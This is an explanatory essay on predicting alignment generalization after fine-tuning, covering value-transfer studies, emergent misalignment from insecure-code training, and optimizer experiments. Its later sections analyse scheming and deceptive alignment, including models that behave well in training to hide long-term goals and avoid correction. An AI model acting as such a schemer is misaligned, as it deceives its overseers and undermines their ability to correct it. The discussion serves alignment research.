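In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu and colleagues measured how training on one value changes many others. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave. The values include pointing out flaws when everyone else agrees, avoiding a preachy tone, and helping with a user's chosen approach after voicing concerns about it.

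The researchers fine-tuned four base models, Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion weights) and Qwen 3 (8 and 30 billion), training a separate copy for each value and method. For preference training, they used DPO on 4,000 pairs of answers per value. The pairs came from public datasets, which had enough suitable ones for only 49 of the 66 values. For supervised training, they had another language model write 5,000 prompts per value for all 66, along with replies that followed the value. This produced 460 fine-tuned models.

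The test consisted of 11,188 value-conflict scenarios. In one, a gardener has read conflicting advice about pruning roses before a frost and demands a clear yes or no. One possible action is to confidently recommend light pruning and say there is no need to ask a local expert. That suits a value of giving direct answers but not one of admitting uncertainty. A language model scored how well each response supported each value.

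Let a be the original model's average score for value v2, from 0 to 1, and a′ its average after training on value v1. The generalization score is

G(v1, v2) = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises or stays the same

G(v1, v2) = (a′ − a) / a if it falls

For example, suppose a model scores 0.60 for avoiding a preachy tone, and training on honest feedback raises this to 0.70. G is then 0.10/0.40 = 0.25, so training closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score of 1. If the score instead fell to 0.45, G would be −0.15/0.60 = −0.25. Dividing by the starting score when the score falls keeps G from going below −1. An earlier version of G divided by 1 − a for both rises and falls, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.57 would have counted as −7.6 instead of −0.4.

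Training on a value strengthened it, with an average G between 0.26 and 0.42 depending on the model and method. The side effects were also large. In the 8-billion-weight Qwen model trained with DPO, the trained value had an average G of 0.33, and the other values moved up or down by an average of 0.18.

### Similar activations predict transfer better than similar descriptions

To predict these scores before training, Liu and colleagues represented each value as a vector (a list of numbers) and measured how similar the vectors were. One method used a standard text-comparison model to turn a written description of each value into a vector. Another used the model's activations to compute a "persona vector". The base model wrote replies that supported the value and replies that opposed it, and the persona vector was the difference between the average activations for the two sets. Liu and colleagues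 predicted that training on one value would strengthen another if their vectors were similar.

The best activation-based methods had a rank correlation of 0.45 with G, compared with 0.05 for the descriptions. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, then of two randomly chosen pairs of values, the pair with the higher similarity score also has the higher G about 65% of the time with the activation-based methods. With the descriptions, it does about 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

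Similarity can predict transfer only up to a limit, because similarity is the same in both directions and transfer may not be. For example, training on honest feedback could make a model less preachy even if training it to be less preachy did not make its feedback more honest. Liu and colleagues estimated this limit by averaging G over the two directions and correlating the result with the original G. The correlation was 0.89, so asymmetry explains little of the shortfall. They also tried building the persona vectors from the actual DPO examples instead of generic ones, but the improvement was small and not statistically significant.

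Persona vectors also helped predict how firmly a model keeps to several values at once. Liu and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model on 64 sets of six values. They then inserted into the conversation a reply that violated one of the trained values, as if the model had written it, and had the user ask for more. Models trained on sets with more similar persona vectors were more likely to return to their trained values, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation with similarity between the values' descriptions was only 0.12 and not significant.

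### One model's results predict another's

The persona vectors gave much the same map of the values in every model, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 between the similarity maps. The generalization scores agreed even more closely, correlating at 0.87 to 0.94 between base models that had the same kind of training. Measuring G in one model therefore predicts the results in another far better than activations do, provided that the training recipe stays the same.

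Agreement fell to between 0.58 and 0.69 when one set of scores came from DPO and the other from supervised training, even when both came from the same base model. The training objective may not be the only reason, because the supervised runs trained the base model directly on synthetic replies, while the DPO runs trained an instruction-tuned copy on existing preference data. The comparison shows that the training recipe matters, but it can't separate the effects of these differences.

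The close agreement between models also has several possible explanations. All four are transformers, and their pretraining data probably overlap, so shared architecture, shared data or both could be responsible. Liu and colleagues used the same fine-tuning examples for every model within each method, and AdamW for every run. Some of the agreement may not depend on which value was trained. For instance, if 4,000 DPO examples of almost any kind made a model more direct, directness scores would rise in every model and the results would correlate. Subtracting each test value's average change before comparing the models would remove this effect.

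### Distance from the training data

A forecast for new situations needs a measure of how much they resemble the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the base model's activations for this as well. They averaged the activations for all the fine-tuning prompts and computed each test prompt's distance from that average as

distance = 1 − cosine similarity

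The distance is 0 if the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular. The prediction is that fine-tuning on harmful answers will affect nearby prompts the most.

The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and dataset, using six models with 14 to 32 billion weights from the Qwen, Gemma and Olmo families. Four combinations used insecure code, four used bad medical advice, two used risky financial advice and two used reckless advice about extreme sports. The test prompts were 822 real requests to chatbots, chosen because a harmful answer was possible, and GPT-5.4 scored the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Distance had an average rank correlation of −0.73 with harmfulness after fine-tuning, compared with −0.07 before it.

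This figure overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any one prompt. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance into groups of up to 20 and correlated the group averages, which removes much of the variation between prompts. If that variation is otherwise random, a correlation of −0.22 across individual prompts would become about −0.71 across groups of 20. They also reported the best layer for each combination, although the pattern appeared in many layers. The correlation also depends on how distance is measured. For Gemma trained on insecure code, ordinary Euclidean distance gave a correlation with the opposite sign, because that distance mostly reflected the overall size of the activations.

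The pattern is still evidence about how misalignment spreads. If fine-tuning simply gave a model an evil character, distance from the training data should not matter. Li and colleagues gave four of the models such a character by instruction alone, and the average correlation was only −0.08. It was −0.75 when the same models were fine-tuned on insecure code instead.

The distance measure failed to predict the effects of small changes in wording. Adding one or a few random tokens to the end of a question hardly changes its meaning, yet it could change the average harmfulness of the answers by more than 50 points. Distance had almost no correlation with these changes. A direction in activation space that Li and colleagues fitted to predict harmfulness did better, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75 for added tokens and paraphrases. But fitting it requires harmfulness scores from the fine-tuned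 model, so it cannot be used to forecast harmfulness before training.

Zhang and colleagues likewise fitted a predictor to the scores of fine-tuned models, but tested it on individual questions. The predictor used only a question's activations before fine-tuning, and it explained 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores on questions left out of the fit. After scoring the model's answers to a smaller sample of prompts, a developer could use a predictor like this to decide which of many untested prompts to check first.

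### Predicting a model left out of the fit

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether their probit line could predict the behaviour of a new model. They left out each of their five models in turn, fitted the line to the other four models for each pair of domains, and used the left-out model's in-domain rates to predict its out-of-domain rates.

They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the left-out model's own average. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. They also left out one model family at a time, such as both Qwen models, so that the fit included no closely related model. The medians were almost as high, at 0.65 and 0.92.

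For unsafe advice, 7 of the 50 tests had a negative R². R² can be misleading when the left-out model's rates hardly vary, because guessing their average is then already very accurate. For OLMo trained on extreme sports and tested on cooking, R² was −6.81, although the typical error was only 14.3 percentage points. Across all the tests that left out one model, the median error was about 10 points for both behaviours. That is accurate enough to distinguish a 10% rate of unsafe advice from a 50% rate, but not to show that a model is safe.

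These scores are not directly comparable with the correlations for representations, because Mukherjee and colleagues had an easier task. They could measure how strongly each fine-tuned model had learned the behaviour, and they also needed out-of-domain results from other models for the same pair of domains. Liu and colleagues had to rank thousands of pairs of values without either measurement.

### What each predictor assumes

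Each predictor depends on something staying the same between the models used to develop or test it and the model it is applied to.

| Predictor | Fine-tuned models it needs | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between values | None | How strongly similar values change together |
| Another model's scores | One for each trained value | The data, objective and optimizer |
| Distance from the training data | None | How quickly the effect fades with distance |
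| In-domain rate | The new model, plus others tested in both domains | The line linking the two domains |

These researchers computed similarity and distance entirely from the model before fine-tuning, so the forecast is the same whether the developer then uses AdamW or Muon. If the two optimizers produced different rankings of side effects, at least one ranking would differ from the forecast. The linear model with two weights shows that optimizers can extend the same data differently.

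This problem affects the in-domain rate less because that rate is measured on the fine-tuned model. If a model trained with Muon learned less of the unsafe advice, its in-domain rate would be lower, and so would the forecast. The forecast would fail only if Muon changed the line used to turn that rate into a forecast, and runs with AdamW alone cannot rule that out.

A predictor may also stop working when the type of training data changes, for example from advice to code. Li and colleagues extracted a "misalignment direction" from the activations of an Olmo model trained on insecure code. When they removed that direction from the activations of the same base model trained on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the medical model's own direction instead reduced them to 1.3%.

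### A factorial test of architecture and optimizer

Researchers could test these assumptions by training every combination of two architectures and two optimizers on the same data. One architecture could be a standard transformer and the other a hybrid that replaces some attention layers with recurrent ones. Olmo 3 and the hybrid described in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) might serve as a ready-made pair. Both have seven billion weights, and their developers trained them on six trillion tokens with about the same compute, though not necessarily on the same text. Comparing one model of each kind also would not separate the effect of architecture from that of the pretraining seed, which alone greatly changed how the 278 otherwise identical models generalized.

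Smaller models pretrained for the purpose would avoid both problems. The experimenters should vary the optimizer in pretraining as well as in fine-tuning. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu and colleagues (a different team) found less forgetting when the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers matched. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) attributes the problems caused by a mismatch to the optimizers' different implicit biases. With two architectures, two pretraining optimizers and five seeds, the experiment needs 20 pretraining runs. Fine-tuning each model with both optimizers and three seeds gives 120 fine-tuned models for every value.

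To keep the comparison fair, the experimenters would tune each optimizer separately and compare models at equal loss. They could choose the learning rate with the lowest loss on held-out examples, as *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) does. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared AdamW and Muon on Qwen3-8B. The losses followed almost identical paths, but Muon ended in a flatter region of the loss landscape on all four datasets. The factorial test would show whether such differences affect values.

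For one value and one fine-tuning stage, the variation in the results splits into four parts:

V = V_architecture + V_optimizer + V_interaction + V_seed

The interaction is the part of an optimizer's effect that depends on the architecture. *Quantifying Individual and Joint Module Impact in Modular Optimization Frameworks* (2024) uses the same kind of decomposition to study the components of search algorithms. Suppose that these are the average rates at which the models agree with false claims outside the training domain:

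| | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 40% | 30% |
| Hybrid | 36% | 50% |

The overall average is 39%. The transformer averages 35% and the hybrid 43%, so each is 4 points from the overall average and V_architecture is 4² = 16. The optimizers average 38% and 40%, so V_optimizer is 1² = 1. Adding these two effects predicts 34% for the transformer with AdamW. The actual figure is 6 points higher, and the other three cells also differ from their predictions by 6 points, so V_interaction is 6² = 36. If results within each cell have a standard deviation of 8 points across seeds, V_seed is 8² = 64. Architecture then accounts for about 14% of the total, the optimizer for 1%, the interaction for 31% and seeds for 55%.

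In this invented case, switching to Muon lowers sycophancy by 10 points in the transformer and raises it by 14 in the hybrid, so the optimizer's 1% understates how much the choice matters. A predictor developed on transformers trained with AdamW could fail badly on the hybrid trained with Muon, even if it worked well when only the architecture or only the optimizer changed.

Too few seeds would make small effects look larger than they are. With two seeds per cell, chance adds an average of 8 to each of the first three parts, so the optimizer's true value of 1 would appear as about 9. With ten seeds, chance adds only 1.6. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares two architectures for game-playing agents, is a useful example of how to design the experiment. Its plan fixed 30 seeds before any run began and used the same seeds for both architectures. It also evaluated each trained agent repeatedly,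 which separates real differences between seeds from randomness in the tests.

The percentages would apply only to the architectures, optimizers and scale that the experimenters chose. Two similar optimizers would produce a small optimizer share, and more varied ones might produce a large one. The amount of pretraining data could also reverse a result. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* that, with enough pretraining data, AdamW overtakes Muon after fine-tuning, and that larger models need fewer tokens per weight to reach this point. They measured performance, not values, but their result is a reason to repeat the test with at least two amounts of pretraining data.

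Researchers could also use the same models to test the predictors directly. They could fit the line between in-domain and out-of-domain rates on the transformers trained with AdamW, then predict the other three cells. If the errors stayed near the 10 points that Mukherjee and colleagues found for new models, developers could keep using the line after changing optimizer or architecture. If the errors were much larger in one cell, developers would need to fit a new line for that combination.

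## What the answer means for arguments about hidden aims

A model could behave well in training because doing so will later serve some other aim. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) calls this scheming when the aim is power for the model itself or for other AIs. A schemer would attend to what its grader rewards, as the late o3 checkpoint did, but only as a means to that aim.

Scheming is an extreme case in which training data does not determine a model's values. A capable schemer and an honest model would give the same answers on every training example, however many were added, so only the inductive bias could favour one over the other.

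Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans, understands its own situation and was trained by standard methods. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. Much of this disagreement is about which solutions training favours among those that fit the training data.

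### Path dependence

Training is path-dependent if the final model depends on the order and route of learning. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, applies the idea to models that all fit the training data. How a model came to fit the data affects its behaviour outside that data if path dependence is high, while similar training processes reach essentially the same solution if it is low.

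Hubinger cited copies of BERT, an early language model, that generalized very differently after fine-tuning on the same data as evidence for high path dependence. The evidence for low path dependence includes grokking, in which networks eventually learn an exact algorithm, and the finding by Mingard and colleagues that SGD and random sampling reach similar functions. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but accepted that many cases could lie in between.

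Carlsmith objects that the term "path dependence" combines several questions, including whether a different random start or slightly different settings would change the result, and whether it matters that training has to build a model step by step. The BERT results address only the first question, because networks sampled at random, without any step-by-step training, would also differ from one another.

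High path dependence is only loosely linked to a bias from the optimizer, and low path dependence to a bias from the architecture, because an optimizer can favour the same solution whatever path training takes. On linearly separable data, for example, gradient descent approaches the same maximum-margin classifier from any starting weights, while sign descent favours a classifier that maximizes a different margin.

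An architecture can also make a model's starting weights matter more. When gradient descent trained u, with w = u², to fit 2·w1 + w2 = 1, changing the starting weights from even to uneven moved the prediction for (0, 1) from about 0 to about 1. When it trained w directly, the same change moved the prediction only from 0.20 to 0.21.

### Hubinger's argument when the route matters

Hubinger assumes that training is so demanding that any successful model must fully understand what its developers want. Three kinds of model could then perform equally well. An internally aligned model has the intended goal built in. A corrigibly aligned model has a pointer to whatever the developers want, and follows it. A deceptively aligned model, which Carlsmith calls a schemer, has some other long-term goal and behaves well to avoid being changed.

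If path dependence is high, the argument runs as follows:

1. Early in training, the model learns rough proxies for the intended goal, such as moving right in a game where the coin is always at the right-hand edge.
2. Gradient descent improves these proxies and the model's knowledge of the world together, with diminishing returns on both. The model therefore understands its training process before its proxies are perfect, which makes internal alignment unlikely.
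3. The model now knows more about the intended goal than its proxies reflect, so connecting that knowledge to its actions would improve performance.
4. A pointer could do this, but it has to pick out exactly the right thing, and every imprecise version costs performance. Hubinger compares it to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which may not be its mother.
5. Turning the existing proxies into long-term goals is a simpler change. The planning that the model already does would then lead it to behave well for now.
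6. Performance no longer depends on which long-term goal the model has, so training has almost no reason to correct it.

The fifth step depends most on the optimizer. Carlsmith points out that gradient descent makes small changes, each of which must improve performance. A goal with a slightly longer time horizon may bring none of the benefit of scheming, in which case gradient descent would not move the model toward it. Earlier training may also have left the model close to the intended goal, so that correcting a slightly wrong idea of honesty takes a smaller change than turning the model into a schemer. This is more likely if the model's aims are a mix of habits and rules of thumb, because scheming would require redirecting all of them.

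On the other hand, so many goals could motivate scheming that one of them might be close. Carlsmith compares this to a town with ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones, where the nearest restaurant is probably Chinese. Which goal is closest could also depend on the optimizer, because SGD, sign descent and Muon measure the length of a step differently. An experiment with one optimizer would therefore not establish which goal is closest under the others.

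### Hubinger's argument when the route does not matter

If path dependence is low, Hubinger compares the finished models instead:

1. Training reaches the solution that its bias favours, whatever the route.
2. The bias includes a preference for algorithms that take little information to specify, and probably some preference for those that run quickly.
3. All three kinds of model need the same knowledge and planning ability, so they differ mainly in how much information it takes to specify their goals.
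4. An internally aligned model has to specify the whole intended goal, and a corrigibly aligned one a correct pointer to it. A deceptive model can use the simplest long-term goal available, so its advantage grows with the complexity of the intended goal.
5. A deceptive model needs extra reasoning to work out that it should behave well, so a preference for speed counts against it. Hubinger expects this preference to be too weak to help.

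This version of the argument would need only a bias from the architecture alone, or an optimizer that favoured simple algorithms whatever path training took.

The evidence for the fifth premise is ambiguous. Hubinger cites translation models whose test loss was worst at about the smallest size that could fit the training data, and concludes that selecting for speed harms generalization. But Carlsmith uses the number of weights an algorithm needs as a measure of simplicity. On that measure, the same result would count against selecting for simplicity.

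Carlsmith also doubts that the saving in the fourth premise is large. Every capable model has to represent honesty and reward anyway, so it needs extra weights only to specify which of these concepts is its goal. If a model represents 2^50 concepts (about 10^15), 50 bits are enough to identify any of them. At one weight per bit, the saving is at most about 50 weights out of a trillion.

Whether 50 bits is small depends on how simplicity affects training. If a simpler goal helps only by freeing weights for other uses, freeing 50 hardly matters. If each extra bit halves a solution's probability, 50 bits make the simpler solution about 10^15 times as likely. In the free energy formula, a difference of 3.8 in λ has the same effect after 10,000 examples. But Carlsmith notes that the extra reasoning scheming requires may also take up weights, and if that reasoning takes even slightly more than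 50 bits, the advantage reverses.

The two versions call for different precautions. If the route training takes matters, developers can intervene early. Hubinger suggests inspecting a model's proxies before it has a reason to hide them. Carlsmith suggests training against bad goals before the model understands its situation, although a pretrained language model may already be close to that point. If the route does not matter, later training would undo early corrections, and developers would have to change the bias itself.

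### The counting argument

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes the general form of a counting argument. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, something drawn from it is probably an X, unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. In Carlsmith's version, an honest model needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training, whereas a schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as it values them over the long term. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore do well in training, so SGD will probably select a schemer.

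Carlsmith does not fully accept this strict version, because SGD might favour one class of models over another, just as Bob might prefer Mexican food however many Chinese restaurants are in town. Carlsmith relies instead on a "hazy" version, in which the many ways to become a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously unless something in training prevents it. Carlsmith concludes in *Scheming AIs* that a fairly large part of the overall case for expecting schemers comes from some version of the counting argument.

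Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the training data is

19,999^99,999,008

Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to most other problems, yet the network generalized. Networks can represent the bad functions, so an inability to do so doesn't explain this result. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their training data but do no better than chance on new data. These networks were often close in weight space to ones that generalized well.

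Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities then depend on how one divides the outcomes. In the 27-setting unit, counting functions and counting settings gave different probabilities for the same output.

### Counting weight settings instead of functions

In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Hubinger replies that the argument should count programs instead of functions. If every bit of a program is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a function that needs only a few specific bits leaves the rest free, so many programs compute it. Programs for simple functions that generalize then outnumber programs for complicated ones that do not, and the argument no longer predicts overfitting. A commenter on Turner's *Many arguments for AI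 x-risk are wrong* (2024) adds that Hubinger and others never meant to argue by counting functions.

For a neural network, the equivalent is counting weight settings. This avoids the overfitting objection but leaves open which kind of model has more settings. Suppose that 20 bits store a model's goal, that one combination gives the intended goal, and that half of the combinations give goals that lead to scheming. Schemers then outnumber honest models by about 500,000 to 1. But if scheming also requires exact values in another 30 bits, while an honest model works with any values there, honest models outnumber schemers by about 2,000 to 1.

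In a later exchange below Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argues that such extra requirements should not count against scheming in a powerful AI. If we assume that the model can already plan and deceive, training does not need to add those abilities to produce a schemer. He accepts that counting gives negligible evidence of danger where scheming is unrealistic for other reasons. The remaining question is whether general planning ability is enough, or whether a schemer also needs dedicated machinery, for instance to check when it could safely stop behaving well.

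Belrose and Pope also reject the assumption that a model stores its goal separately from the rest of its machinery, and regard a goal as a description of patterns in behaviour. Without a separate store, changing some of the model's bits might break it instead of giving it a new goal. They describe a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. A longer search would probably find plans that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the room forever and never operating, rather than a plot to take over the hospital. This weakens the case for counting goals, but a model without a separate goal store could still behave well when it expects to be tested and badly otherwise.

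### What each side needs to be true

| Argument | About volume | About the optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Counting weight settings | Schemers fill far more of the reachable weights that fit than honest models do | It finds solutions roughly in proportion to volume, or its preferences do not favour honest models enough to compensate |
| Hubinger's, with high path dependence | No claim about total volume, but a scheming goal lies close to the half-trained model | Small steps towards that goal each improve performance |
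| Belrose and Pope's low estimate | Schemers fill little of that space, or their larger share does not matter | It does not lead to scheming, and strongly favours honest models if schemers fill more of the space |

The experiments with random sampling do not settle which of these positions is right. Where SGD and random sampling agree, the results support using volume as a guide to what training finds, which supports the method of counting weight settings, but they do not show that schemers have the larger volume. Where SGD does much better than random sampling, the optimizer's biases matter too, but nobody has measured whether those biases favour honesty.

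The success of deep learning on ordinary test data is also weaker evidence against scheming than Belrose and Pope suggest. It refutes the uniform count over functions, but a schemer would do well on those tests too. A commenter on their essay mentions an agent that learned to move right because the coin was always at the right edge of the level. Placing the coin at random in a few percent of the training levels fixed the problem. Similarly, when Baines and colleagues changed 2% of the examples, their models largely switched motives. Such examples work because the two rules require different actions in them, but a schemer that recognized the examples as training would respond correctly to all of them.

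### Whether measured biases can rank honesty against scheming

Most theory about inductive bias concerns frequencies, norms and margins, and none of these directly ranks honesty against scheming. Quintin Pope raised this problem in a review of papers on inductive bias, many of them about the neural tangent kernel. For gradient descent with small steps, the kernel shows how training on one input x changes the output f on another input x′:

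K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where the gradients are with respect to the weights. In the linear model with two weights, K is 5 for the input (2, 1) with itself and 1 for (2, 1) with (0, 1). Raising the first output by 1 therefore raises the second by 1/5, which is the prediction of 0.20 that gradient descent gave earlier.

The kernel also shows which patterns of output a network learns fastest. In a new network, these patterns resemble waves, which are easy to rank by frequency. Pope notes that they are much harder to rank by how far they would incline the network towards a particular value, such as liking geese.

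Belrose and Pope nevertheless use networks' bias towards low-frequency functions as evidence against scheming. The outputs of these functions change little when their inputs change, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could escape. But a small change in the text may produce a large change in a pretrained model's activations. Belrose and Pope also expect networks that behave like collections of shallow networks to have difficulty with the chains of reasoning that scheming needs. A model that writes out its reasoning can spread such a chain over many steps, so this difficulty may not prevent scheming.

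A more promising response is to measure a pretrained model's bias in terms of the concepts it has already learned. Pope suggests estimating the kernels of pretrained language models, because pretraining may have made meaningful behaviours easier to learn. Even rough estimates might be enough to rank behaviours, though Pope had found no paper that attempted this.

In the two-weight model, earlier learning can change the kernel even when the architecture and optimizer stay the same. When gradient descent trains u, with w = u², and w1 and w2 are equal, a small step that raises the output for (2, 1) raises the output for (0, 1) by 0.2 times as much. This ratio is 0.71 if earlier training has made w2 ten times as large as w1, and 0.02 if it has made w1 ten times as large as w2.

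The same idea suggests measuring a goal's simplicity in terms of the model's own representations. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be the more complicated concept, but once a model has learned both, aiming at one may be as simple as aiming at the other. Persona vectors predicted how training on one value changes another, and did so much better than written descriptions, which is some evidence that a model's own representations are the better measure.

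To apply this to scheming, researchers could train one copy of a small model to pursue a hidden aim and another to be honest, bring both to the same training loss, and compare the volumes around them in parameter space. They could also start many runs from the shared pretrained weights with different optimizers and count how many of the resulting models scheme and how many are honest. Both tests would need a way to recognize scheming that did not rely on the model's behaviour in training. A model deliberately trained to scheme might also differ from one that began scheming without being trained to.
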